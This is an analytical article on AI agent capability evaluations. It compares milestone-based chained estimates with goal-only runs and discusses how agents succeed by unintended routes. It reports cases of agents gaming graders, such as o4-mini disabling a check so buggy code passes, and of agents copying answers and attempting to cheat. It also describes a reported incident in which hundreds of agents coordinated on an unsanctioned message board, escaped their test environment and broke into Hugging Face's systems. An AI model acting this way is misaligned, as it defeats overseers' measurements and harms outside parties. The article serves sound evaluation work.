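# Goal-only runs as a check on milestone-based estimates of what AI agents can do

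## How hard tasks are split into milestones and their success rates multiplied

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called scaffolding, that prompts it repeatedly and lets it act on a computer by running commands, writing code or browsing the web. A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do. For dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a network or setting up a working copy of itself on a rented server, evaluators want to know how likely the agent is to complete the whole task. This is hard to measure for long tasks, because an agent may succeed only once in hundreds or thousands of tries. Evaluators therefore often split the task into milestones, which are intermediate results they expect the agent to reach on the way to the goal. They measure how often the agent gets from each milestone to the next and multiply the rates. They use the product, called a chained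 estimate, as an estimate of the success rate on the full task, but it leaves out every success by a route they did not list.

These numbers feed into safety cases. The glossary of the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. A developer can include an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, describes this as the implicit argument whenever capability evaluations are used to show that a system is safe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a finding of sufficient inability as a solid safety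 case by itself. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) separates direct inability arguments, where the system fails at the full harmful task, from indirect ones, where it lacks a skill the task is thought to require. A chained estimate falls somewhere between the two because it uses performance on the parts to make a claim about the full task.

Underestimates are the worrying error here, and they can matter even when the true success rate is small. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that an evaluation typically uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If attempt *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). If one attempt in 400 succeeds on average, a thousand attempts have a 92% chance of at least one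 success. The chance would be lower if attempts tended to fail together. For some tasks, the developer may not be willing to accept even one success.

### Counting successes in full runs

The full-task success probability, p, is the chance that the agent, starting from scratch, ends with the goal condition met. The direct way to estimate p is to run the task N times and divide the number of successes by N. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, and it does not depend on a theory about how the agent will go about the task.

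The plain method can take too many runs. Let m be the expected number of runs up to and including the first success. The evaluators always do one run, and with probability 1 − p it fails and they expect to need m more, so m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. A task with a success rate of 1 in 400 takes 400 runs on average to succeed once, and 400 runs still have a 37% chance of producing no success. At one in a million, with each run lasting hours, the plain method is impractical.

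### The product formula and prepared states

The way round this is to break one rare event into several less rare ones. Let S1 be the state in which the agent has reached the first milestone, S2 the state in which it has reached the second as well, and so on up to Sn, where the last milestone is the goal itself. Then

P(full task) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S2) × … × P(Sn | Sn−1)

where the bar means "given that the agent has already got to". Evaluators estimate each factor separately, by starting the agent many times at the milestone before and counting how often it reaches the next.

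To start partway through a task, an agent needs a prepared state in which the earlier milestones are already complete. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to make one. A human can write a model solution to the earlier milestones, or the evaluators can draw at random from the agent's own runs that got that far. Højmark and colleagues used the second method in their tests. They saved the text of each successful run and the number of messages the agent had left, so the next stage started with the earlier work and only the remaining messages.

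The choice of starting state for each milestone affects the estimated success rate. A human-written state may be tidier than anything the agent would have left, which makes the next milestone too easy, or it may follow a style the agent handles badly. Sampling states from the agent's own successful attempts avoids these problems, but the agent must have passed the earlier milestones at least sometimes. If it passed only a handful of times, every later trial starts from the same few transcripts.

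*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme case to illustrate another, subtler problem. Suppose a hidden factor determines at the start whether everything in a run will work or nothing will, and everything works one time in 20. An evaluator who tests two milestones separately, each from a fresh start, measures 1/20 at both and multiplies to get 1/400. The real rate is 1/20, because a run that gets through the first milestone always gets through the second. The formula is still correct, but the rate measured at the second milestone is not P(S2 | S1). Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues define the "transport assumption" as the claim that success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as those from states an agent reaches by itself, and note that the milestone tests do not check it.

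Even a perfect chained estimate gives the success rate for only a single pass through the task. How quickly the risk grows over many attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a 1/20 success rate, and the agent gets ten attempts, where each try at one milestone counts as an attempt. Its chance of finishing is about 2% if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but nearly 9% if it keeps the first milestone after passing it.

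### The order of fallbacks at Google DeepMind

The milestone method for agents comes from a 2024 Google DeepMind paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues on evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It was one of four methods, to be tried in order until one gave an answer.

1. Run the full task several times and take the share of successes.
2. If no run succeeds, measure each milestone from a prepared state and multiply. Phuong's team ran the agent ten times per milestone in its self-proliferation tasks (tasks such as acquiring resources or setting up infrastructure). It combined the results with a Bayesian calculation, which gives an upper bound above zero even when every run fails.
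3. If the agent gets nowhere on some milestone, bring in a human expert. At each step the model produces a number of possible next actions, which the evaluators sort by how probable the model makes them, and the expert picks the first that looks like progress.
4. Failing that, take a solution written by a human and compute the probability that the model would produce exactly those actions, token by token.

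The third method turns help into a probability. Picking the i-th option on the list counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, which is the same as multiplying the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), or 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Højmark and colleagues object that even picking the first option halves the estimate. An agent whose top-ranked action was right at ten steps in a row, and which therefore needed no help, would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024. They found that these scores bore little relation to the agents' actual success rates.

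The fourth method considers only one of the enormous number of texts that would solve the task, so its result is a lower bound and may be too low by many orders of magnitude. The milestone product is much less narrow, but it can also be too low, because it counts only success by way of the ordered milestones that the evaluators wrote down, while a full run counts any way of reaching the goal.

### What chaining buys

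This narrowing is worth accepting because it makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a task has two milestones, the agent passes each with probability 1/20, and the only way to succeed is to pass both in order. The true success rate is 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400, or 0.0025. The evaluators can do at most 100 full runs.

If they spend the budget on full runs, about 95 of the 100 will fail at the first milestone, so only about five will test the second. Their estimate can only be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, none of which is close to 0.0025. If they instead stop each run at the first milestone and start another 100 from there, each half gets 100 runs, and the estimate can move in steps of 1/10,000. This takes roughly the same computing time, because each of the 200 runs covers only part of the task, but that doesn't include the work of preparing the starting states.

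| | 100 full runs | 100 runs at each of two milestones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimate | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Variance of the estimate | 0.0000249 | 0.0000026 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0050 | 0.0016 |
| Chance that the estimate is exactly zero | 78% | 1.2% |

The variance of a success rate q measured over N runs is q(1 − q)/N. For full runs, q is 0.0025, so the variance is 0.0025 × 0.9975/100. For each milestone, q is 0.05, so the variance v is 0.05 × 0.95/100, and the product of two independent milestone estimates has variance 2q²v + v². The full-run variance is about 9.6 times the chained variance, and a simulation of ten million such experiments gave a ratio of 9.5. Højmark and colleagues prove more generally that chaining never increases the variance when the milestones really do make up the task. Their formula omits the v² term and would give a ratio of 10.5 here, but the inequality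 still holds when the term is included.

Splitting the task further helps, with diminishing returns. Four equally hard milestones with the same overall success rate of 1/400 would cut the variance about 27-fold, and eight would cut it about 43-fold. Evaluators are therefore tempted to write longer lists, but each added milestone is another step the agent might not need.

### When the product equals the full-task rate

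Success on the full task divides into two parts that do not overlap:

P(goal) = P(goal by the expected route) + P(goal by any other route)

The chained estimate covers only the first term. It equals the full-task rate only if the second term is zero, which requires that every milestone is necessary, that the listed order is the only possible one, and that no other route to the goal exists. Højmark and colleagues identify this as the assumption behind the milestone method. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, who study how much can be certified from an unbroken record of failures, make it a formal condition of their model that no milestone is skipped and no alternative route exists.

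Suppose the agent in the example above also has a shortcut, which works in one run out of 50. Its real success rate is then 1/400 + 1/50, or 9/400, nine times the chained estimate. Running each milestone ten thousand times instead of a hundred would make the evaluators more confident in the estimate of 1/400 without revealing the shortcut.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is much older than AI agents, and in its older uses, reaching a later event usually guarantees that the earlier ones happened. Reliability engineers use a version called subset simulation to estimate the chance that a structure fails. If failure means that a beam bends by more than ten centimetres, the intermediate events can be bending by more than four and by more than seven, and no beam reaches ten without passing both. Multilevel splitting, a closely related method, does the same with levels of a score. *Estimating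 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model behaviours too rare for plain sampling, and reports fewer false estimates of zero. An agent's milestones have no such guarantee, because the people who wrote the list had to judge whether reaching each milestone requires passing the ones before it.

How good that judgement is depends on the task. In one of the Google DeepMind tasks, the agent had to set up a Bitcoin wallet, and the milestones were to download the software, create a wallet and generate an address. It is hard to see another order for these steps or another way to do the task, though an agent able to write the cryptography itself might skip the download. The same suite included a task involving a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. This worm worked by querying a language model, and Phuong's team reported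 difficulty defining milestones at all because so much depended on how that model behaved. Multiplying the milestones' success rates may well give a better estimate for the wallet task than a modest number of full runs would, but the worm task had no obvious list of milestones to use.

A whole safety case can depend on the same kind of premise. Google DeepMind has argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, on the grounds that this would require both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes that both are required by looking for severe harm that needed no stealth. The reviewers' examples include a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in 2024 and a bad software deployment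 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. These accidents do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done anything similar, but they do show that stealth was not a necessary step, which testing the model's stealth could not have revealed.

Evaluators can check a chained estimate with a probe, a set of full attempts in which they tell the agent the goal but give it no milestones, hints or prepared states. They grade each of these goal-only runs by whether the goal condition holds at the end, then read the transcripts to see how the agent got there. A probe tests the no-other-route part of the condition, which says that the agent never reaches the goal without passing every milestone in the listed order. A single success by another route refutes that part if it would also work outside the test environment, but repeated failures do not establish it. A probe tests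 the transport assumption only indirectly, because a success rate above the chained estimate could come from unlisted routes or from unrepresentative prepared states, and evaluators can tell which only by reading the transcripts. There seems to be no standard protocol for the whole procedure, and its parts come from separate papers. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues supply the formal condition. Højmark and colleagues supply the comparison, having graded full runs by their final answers alone and found the chained estimates mostly too low.

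## What counts as success by another route

An off-path success is a run in which the goal condition holds at the end although the agent did not pass every milestone in the listed order. Passing a milestone means reaching that state, whether or not the grader recorded it. The full-task success rate is P(expected route), which a chained estimate covers, plus P(any other route), which it leaves out. Goal-only runs count both, but they also let in successes that could never happen outside the test. P(any other route) therefore has two parts:

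P(any other route) = P(valid alternative route) + P(test artefact)

An alternative route is valid if it would also exist in the real situation that the estimate is about, rather than being a test artefact that depends on a flaw in the test environment or the grader.

Suppose 200 goal-only runs produce 16 successes: two by the expected route, six by a valid alternative and eight through a flaw in the grader. If the milestone tests are accurate, the chained estimate will be about 1%, while the raw success rate is 8%. The evaluators want the success rate without the flaw, which is at least 4% based on these runs. It could be higher because some of the eight runs that stopped after finding the flaw might otherwise have succeeded by a valid route. Replacing the chained estimate with the raw rate would remove an underestimate of up to eightfold, but the raw rate could be double the correct figure.

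### How a list of milestones leaves out valid solutions

Højmark and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens, with examples from their own tasks and from Google DeepMind's.

The agent may complete the milestones in a different order. Google DeepMind's product-building task lists signing up for Spoonacular, a service that supplies recipe data to other programs, before installing Flask, a toolkit for building websites, but an agent could install Flask first. If the grader accepts either order, the estimate is unaffected. But suppose the agent starts with Flask in half its runs and finishes one run in ten whichever way it starts. A grader that accepts only the listed order will then give an estimate of 1/20 when the true rate is 1/10. Some tasks have no natural order. In a bug-fixing task from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the agent can fix the errors in any order.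 When a task has four interchangeable milestones, the agent can complete them in 24 different orders, and a list covers only one.

An agent can also skip a milestone or get past it by luck. One of Højmark and colleagues' tasks included a step with 12 possible answers, one of them correct, so an agent that had failed every earlier step could still guess correctly one time in 12. Guessing makes the most difference for weak agents. Suppose an agent passes the earlier milestones in one run out of 20, and then always gets this step right, but guesses in the other runs. Passing the milestones gives it a 5% success rate. Guessing adds 19/20 × 1/12, or about 8%, so most of its successes are guesses. An agent that passed the earlier milestones nine times in ten would gain less than one percentage point. Evaluators use chaining when full runs rarely succeed, and in those cases lucky guesses can make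 up a large share of the successes.

Agents can also succeed by methods the evaluators never thought of. Højmark and colleagues expected agents to solve one maths problem in kilometres per hour, but a model worked in marathons per hour instead. Evaluators can find reorderings and skipped steps by going through their list of milestones carefully, but they can't find unforeseen methods that way. The problem is worse for more open-ended tasks. Højmark and colleagues give the example of building a website for hex chess, which is played on hexagonal cells. A programmer can choose among many web frameworks and ways to code the rules. If the evaluators start every later milestone from one human-written solution, all the later trials inherit that solution's choices.

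Finally, an agent may pass a milestone without the grader recording it, because the agent used the wrong syntax, forgot to submit its progress, or did the reasoning without writing it down. Such a run can look like an off-path success even if the agent followed the expected route exactly. The wrongly recorded failure still makes the chained estimate too low, but the remedy is to correct the grader and recalculate. Some cases are hard to classify. Højmark and colleagues saw models give the correct output of a long program without running it, and it is impossible to tell from the output alone whether a model worked it out silently or guessed.

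### Valid routes and test artefacts

Evaluators can decide whether an off-path success belongs in the estimate by asking whether the route would exist in the situation the estimate is about. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, uses nearly the same test to define "solution contamination". In these cases, an agent relies on information that the evaluators didn't intend it to have and that the realistic setting wouldn't offer. CAISI's other category, "grader gaming", covers solutions that score well on an automatic grader without solving the intended task.

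Many cases are easy to judge. CAISI found that agents had discovered a solution string accidentally left in a configuration file, which no real target would contain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of past bugs from open-source software, OpenAI's model o3 looked up later versions of the code that already contained the fix. A programmer facing a new bug has no later version to copy. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had to fix a bug that made a built-in check fail, but it disabled the check instead, so the code passed the tests with the bug still in it.

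CVE-Bench is harder to judge. Its tasks use known vulnerabilities in web applications. To show that it can exploit one, the agent must produce a particular effect on the server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding. In one case GPT-4o was meant to send a request that would put the server into an infinite loop. Instead it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success.

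GPT-4o failed if the estimate is about exploiting that vulnerability, but it may have succeeded by an unlisted route if the estimate is about an attacker who only wants the server down. The second reading holds only if real servers are as easy to overwhelm as the one in the test, and many are not, because their operators limit how much traffic they accept from a single sender. The run could therefore be a valid alternative route for an estimate about small unprotected servers and a test artefact for one about large commercial sites. The evaluators have to write down which situation they mean before they can sort the successes.

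The benchmark's developers have since closed several such routes. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (ddkang) explains that the benchmark must stop agents from succeeding through "shortcuts or legitimate paths that our evaluation doesn't capture", and reports lower success rates after the fixes. Closing these routes makes sense for a benchmark that measures one skill, but in a probe, closing the legitimate paths would remove the successes the evaluators are looking for.

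Published answers raise a similar problem. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, each of which requires the agent to find a secret string called a flag by attacking a program or studying files. Competitors often post walkthroughs afterwards, and CAISI found agents downloading these and copying the flag. Such successes are artefacts if the estimate is about attacking systems whose weaknesses nobody has described. But real attackers also read published instructions for exploiting old software, so an agent that learned a method from a walkthrough and then carried it out against the target would have used a route open to them too. Copying the flag is different because a victim's secrets are not normally on a public web page.

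Looking up answers can raise scores considerably. CAISI cites Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, which found that models were searching online for answers to the benchmarks they were taking. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

In other cases the new route is a better way to do the job. In *MCPVerse*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 250 tasks to carry out with real software tools and graded only the outcome. For each task, annotators had marked a minimal set of tools that could solve it. On one task, Claude-4-Sonnet started with the annotated route and got an error because it supplied the wrong type of value in an authorisation field. It gave up when it had only the annotated tools, but when it had more than 220 tools, it responded to the same error by switching to a general tool for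 fetching content and finished the task.

Lei and colleagues call this "hacking", although they do not penalise it in grading. It is a valid alternative route if the agent would have a similar tool in real use, as many agents do. If the error had been a deliberate refusal of access, the route would still have been real, though the agent's user might have objected to it. If evaluators supply only the tools needed for the expected route, they can remove alternatives like this before any run begins.

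It is less clear how common such switches were. Three of the 12 models scored higher with the larger set of tools: Qwen3-235B-2507 rose from 44.8% to 53.2%, GLM-4.5 from 55.0% to 59.1%, and Claude-4-Sonnet from 62.3% to 62.4%. Lei and colleagues attribute the gains to new routes, but they describe only one case and do not count the rest. A larger set also makes it harder to pick the right tool, so the change in score is the net of successes gained through new routes and successes lost to poor tool choices.

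### How often CAISI found unintended solutions

CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for successes by unintended means. A language-model tool flagged possible cases, and people checked each one.

| Benchmark | Unintended solution | Tasks and runs | Confirmed successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 40 tasks, number of runs varied by model | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
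| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | 498 tasks, one run per model | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a general fix | 498 tasks, one run per model | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Produced the effect without the intended vulnerability | 15 tasks, number of runs varied by model | Several, by Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |

These counts are only a rough guide. CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes, so different benchmarks cover different models and numbers of runs, and it warns that its tool may have missed cases. GPT-5's three successes on Cybench against o3's one could partly reflect how many times each model ran. Only the SWE-bench Verified counts convert easily into rates, which are about 1% of runs for o4-mini and 0.4% for o3. Such rates hardly affect a benchmark on which models usually succeed, but they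 would seriously distort the results for a task with a true success rate of 1 in 400. If 1% of runs produced false successes, these would outnumber real ones by four to one.

Agents tried other routes to success much more often than those routes worked. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. A lucky guess can get an agent past a step with 12 possible answers, but not past a long secret string. Agents also edited their own copies of a target's source code, presumably to weaken the real target, but the edits had no effect on it.

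More recent models also try to cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that every model it analysed attempted to cheat on AISI's cyber tasks at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a figure of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI counted attempts and the table above counts successes, so this figure should not be read as a large rise on CAISI's. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. It also says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published capability results.

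### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation, ExploitGym, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. In ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a specified vulnerability and must develop a working attack that retrieves a flag. Most agents ran on an internal research model and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

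Scores from these runs don't measure how well the agents can do the assigned task. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified vulnerability, which on some tasks could not yield the flag. On those tasks P(expected route) is zero, so any recorded success must have come by another route. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, which gave them the answer to any of their tasks without attacking the target. They held back because they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject such an answer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so an agent could have got full marks for an attack that was impossible to carry out.

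The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI said that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If both figures are right and cover the same tasks, some of the recorded correct answers must have come by another route. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

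The runs also show a different capability, that a group of agents could break out of containment and compromise a real company's systems. The agents took this route outside the test, so it does exist there. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion in its July statement, writing that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Nobody had assigned the breakout or the compromise, so a chained estimate of success on ExploitGym would have had no milestone for either.

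The incident shows that such an attack is possible, but a single event can't give a success rate. It also involved hundreds of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and OpenAI later found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the ChatGPT production set-up. That reduction matters for estimating how often a deployed product would do this, but it doesn't show that the underlying models are unable to.

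OpenAI and METR differ over what the agents were after. OpenAI's July statement described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had set out to take test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Its August report also said they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It identified an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When limited to one main motive per agent, it classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or transcripts.

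This is weak evidence for either account. The two motives overlapped heavily, Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the classifying, had taken part in the attack. In CAISI's terms, stealing solutions would be solution contamination and fooling the scorer would be grader gaming. Either would make the agents' results on the assigned task an artefact, but what they did to Hugging Face is the same under both. The difference matters more for predicting whether agents would do the same thing elsewhere, since an agent that attacks in order to fool a scorer has no such reason to attack when there is no scorer.

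### Intent, rules or the real threat

Evaluators disagree about how to decide whether a success counts. CAISI goes by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing something unwanted, because any unintended solution can make an evaluation measure the wrong thing. CAISI is concerned with external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the test. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, since a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that exploits the loopholes.

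AISI says an agent cheats if it takes a shortcut that is out of scope for the task or that the rules forbid. This definition is easier to apply than a test of intent, and it suits the question of whether an agent stays within its limits. But real attackers don't follow an evaluator's rules. One common kind of cheating that AISI lists is attacking a system other than the assigned target. In a real network, breaking into a neighbouring machine may be the easiest way to reach the one the attacker wants. Another kind, probing the evaluation software for the answer, has no equivalent in a real attack.

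The alternative is to start from the threat and count as success any route that would work for a real attacker. AISI tends to take this approach when it designs tests. In one evaluation, it gave agents access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it. This access opens up realistic routes but also makes published answers easier to find. OpenAI ran into the same difficulty in training. It says people often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which shortcuts to allow.

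Judging a probe by the evaluators' intent alone has a serious drawback. The evaluators wrote the expected route, so in a sense they intended the agent to follow it. If every departure from that route counts as a violation, no probe can contradict a chained estimate. CAISI's reason for caring about intent suggests a solution. The evaluators' intent should determine which real situation the estimate is about, and the facts of that situation should determine which routes count. On this reading, flooding the server counts as success if the evaluators set out to estimate the chance that an agent takes such a server down, even if they had only thought of doing it through the vulnerability.

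The stricter view is still reasonable when the aim is to measure a skill. Skill at exploiting vulnerabilities can carry over to many other targets, whereas flooding a weak server is little evidence of how an agent would do against others. An evaluator comparing two models' hacking skills should therefore leave the flooding run out, but a developer arguing that its model can't bring down such servers has to count it, because the agent brought one down.

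## How to run an attempt that is given only the goal

Evaluators need to decide what they are estimating before any agent runs, because that determines whether an outcome such as flooding the server counts as a success. If they wait until they have seen the transcripts, they can accept or reject a success to get the result they prefer.

The evaluators then write the goal as an end state that a program can check. Suppose a chained estimate covers stealing customer records from a small company's network, with four milestones: find the database server, steal an employee's password, log in, and copy the records out. In a goal-only run, the program checks only whether a copy of the records exists on a machine outside the network when the run ends. An agent that copied the records from an unprotected backup, without stealing a password, would also meet this condition.

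### The prompt and the starting point

The prompt for a goal-only run contains the goal, any limits that would apply in the real situation, and practical details about the agent's machine. It leaves out milestones and hints, and also submission points, where the agent has to hand in an intermediate result, such as a password, before it can continue. A submission point reveals that the result exists and is worth finding, and it blocks an agent that could reach the goal without that result.

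Benchmarks that run a task from start to finish can still require the agent to pass an intermediate check. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 920 real vulnerabilities in open-source software. In its end-to-end setting, the agent has to find a vulnerability, write an input that triggers it, and repair the code. The benchmark tests the triggering input before the agent goes on to the repair, so an agent that could find the flaw by reading the code and fix it directly would still fail without a working input. A goal-only version would grade only the repaired program. The benchmark also has a patch-only setting, which starts the agent from a prepared state with a working input and the crash logs. Shi and colleagues report that agents are good at repairs, but that trouble finding and triggering the vulnerabilities lowers their end-to-end results.

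People can give hints too. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes sessions in which a person watches the agent and suggests things to try between its actions. These sessions give AISI a sense of how close an agent is to solving a task, but a success in one of them isn't a goal-only success.

The agent should start where the task would start in reality, with no milestone completed, but evaluators sometimes choose a later point. Ghanem says that AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks of many machines, assume that the attacker already has initial access. A full run on such a range measures the chance of success given that access. To estimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, evaluators would have to multiply by the chance of getting in, and the product would again leave out some routes, such as stealing the same records from an outside supplier.

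The environment also has to contain more than the expected route. Ghanem notes that many ranges built for training people allow only a narrow set of actions, because they are meant to demonstrate a particular vulnerability. In most capture-the-flag challenges, every machine can reach every other one and there are few false leads. A goal-only run in such an environment will probably follow the expected route because the designers built little else. AISI instead runs many virtual machines on its own servers, which lets it include Windows systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and monitoring tools.

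### Matching the runs to the chained estimate

A gap between the goal-only success rate and the chained estimate means little unless the evaluators keep the rest of the set-up the same, including the exact version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version AISI had tested a few weeks earlier.

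The agent should also have the same tools in the goal-only runs as in the milestone tests. If it had only the tools for the expected route when it took the milestone tests, the evaluators should repeat those tests with a wider set rather than restrict the goal-only runs to the narrow one.

A goal-only run can fail because its token budget, which caps how much text the model can process, is too small. Suppose the agent gets 2.5 million tokens for each of four milestone tests and uses most of each allowance. It will need nearly 10 million for the full task. If a goal-only run also stops at 2.5 million, the agent will usually run out partway, and its failures will seem to confirm a low chained estimate. Højmark and colleagues avoid this by passing on only the remaining messages, which gives the chain and the full run the same total allowance.

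The evaluators should also fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose the true success rate is 5%, and they stop at the first success and divide one by the number of runs so far. Their estimate will average about 16%, more than three times the true rate, because an early success produces a very high figure.

One run per task is rarely enough to show what an agent can do. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks in Thinkingbox, their test environment for office work such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of its attempts, but it completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once. With only one attempt per task, it would on average have failed about four in ten of the tasks it could sometimes do.

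Evaluators also need a rule for runs that break down. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on long security tasks. They fixed the settings, run order and analysis plan before starting their formal comparisons, and they kept an append-only record that separated infrastructure failures from agent failures. Without a rule like this, evaluators could blame an inconvenient result on a faulty server and leave it out.

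### Resetting the environment

Each run has to start from the same state, because an agent can use whatever an earlier one left behind. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research institute, set hacking challenges for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. They saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made, so in effect it started from a prepared state that nobody had meant to create.

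Progress left over from earlier runs can badly distort a success rate. Suppose a task has two milestones and an agent passes each one time in 20, so 100 full runs produce 0.25 successes on average. If the evaluators undo the final result after each success but leave the first milestone in place once any run has passed it, 100 runs will produce about four successes on average, about 16 times the correct number.

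Thinkingbox keeps attempts separate by restoring the starting database before each one and giving each its own session with the tools. Li and colleagues say attempts must not share database rows, cached tool data or side effects. Simultaneous runs need the same separation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been exchanging messages, so their results could not count as independent attempts.

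Sperisen and colleagues point out that agents could also exploit leftover progress in real attacks, if a company has only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in. Evaluators who want to study that threat can deliberately put the same traces of an earlier attack into the starting state of every run.

### How end-state checks work and fail

The simplest check compares the agent's answer with the flag, as in capture-the-flag challenges such as Cybench's. Ghanem says this makes grading easy, but it shows only that the agent found the string. AISI also wanted its ranges to measure effects, such as whether the agent could get data out of the network or change the behaviour of simulated industrial equipment.

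Thinkingbox checks databases. When an attempt ends, it works out what has changed since the start and applies a set of conditions that the agent can't see. The result is

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

where each c is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failed condition fails the whole attempt. The agent can use its tools in any order as long as it ends up with the required changes. It fails if it makes a wrong change, misses one, or makes an extra one, such as altering another customer's record while processing a refund.

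Failing an agent for extra changes makes sense for refunds but usually not for a theft. Suppose one agent reaches the customer records by creating a new administrator account, and another logs in with a stolen password. Both agents get the records, but they leave the network in different states. If the evaluators require an exact match with the final state of a reference solution that used the password, they will fail the agent that created the account. The grading then favors the expected route even though the prompt leaves it out.

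Evaluators can judge success by checking only what the goal requires. If the estimate is about an undetected theft, they can add the condition that no alarm has gone off, because avoiding detection is part of the threat. But each added condition can only lower the measured success rate, so it needs a reason from the real situation.

Grading an attempt by comparing it with a reference solution can fail correct work and pass faulty work. AutoPatchBench, which Shi and colleagues discuss, compares the state of a program after the agent's repair with its state after the original developers' repair. A correct repair may produce a different state and fail, while a repair that introduces a related vulnerability may produce a state similar enough to pass. CyberGym-E2E instead runs the developers' tests to check whether the program still works.

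The agent must not be able to change the check. In CyberGym-E2E, the agent works in the same environment as the code, as a programmer would, but restrictions stop it from altering the test script. This is a sensible precaution, given the attempted cheating that AISI found.

Evaluators can test a check before using it. For each vulnerability, Shi and colleagues confirmed that the triggering input worked on the old version of the program and failed on the repaired one. They also had an AI agent prepare the developers' tests, and an expert who then reviewed the results rejected 26% of the candidate tasks. Shao and colleagues confirmed that each of their tasks had at least one valid solution. For a probe, it would also help to reach the goal by an unusual route and see whether the check still records a success.

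### Logging milestones without telling the agent

A failed full run can be hard to interpret. If evaluators want to know whether an agent can copy records once it has logged in to the database server, a run in which the agent never finds the server gives them no information about that step. Shao and colleagues raise this objection to relying on final success alone. It also applies to goal-only runs, because they don't use prepared states to start the agent at the step being studied.

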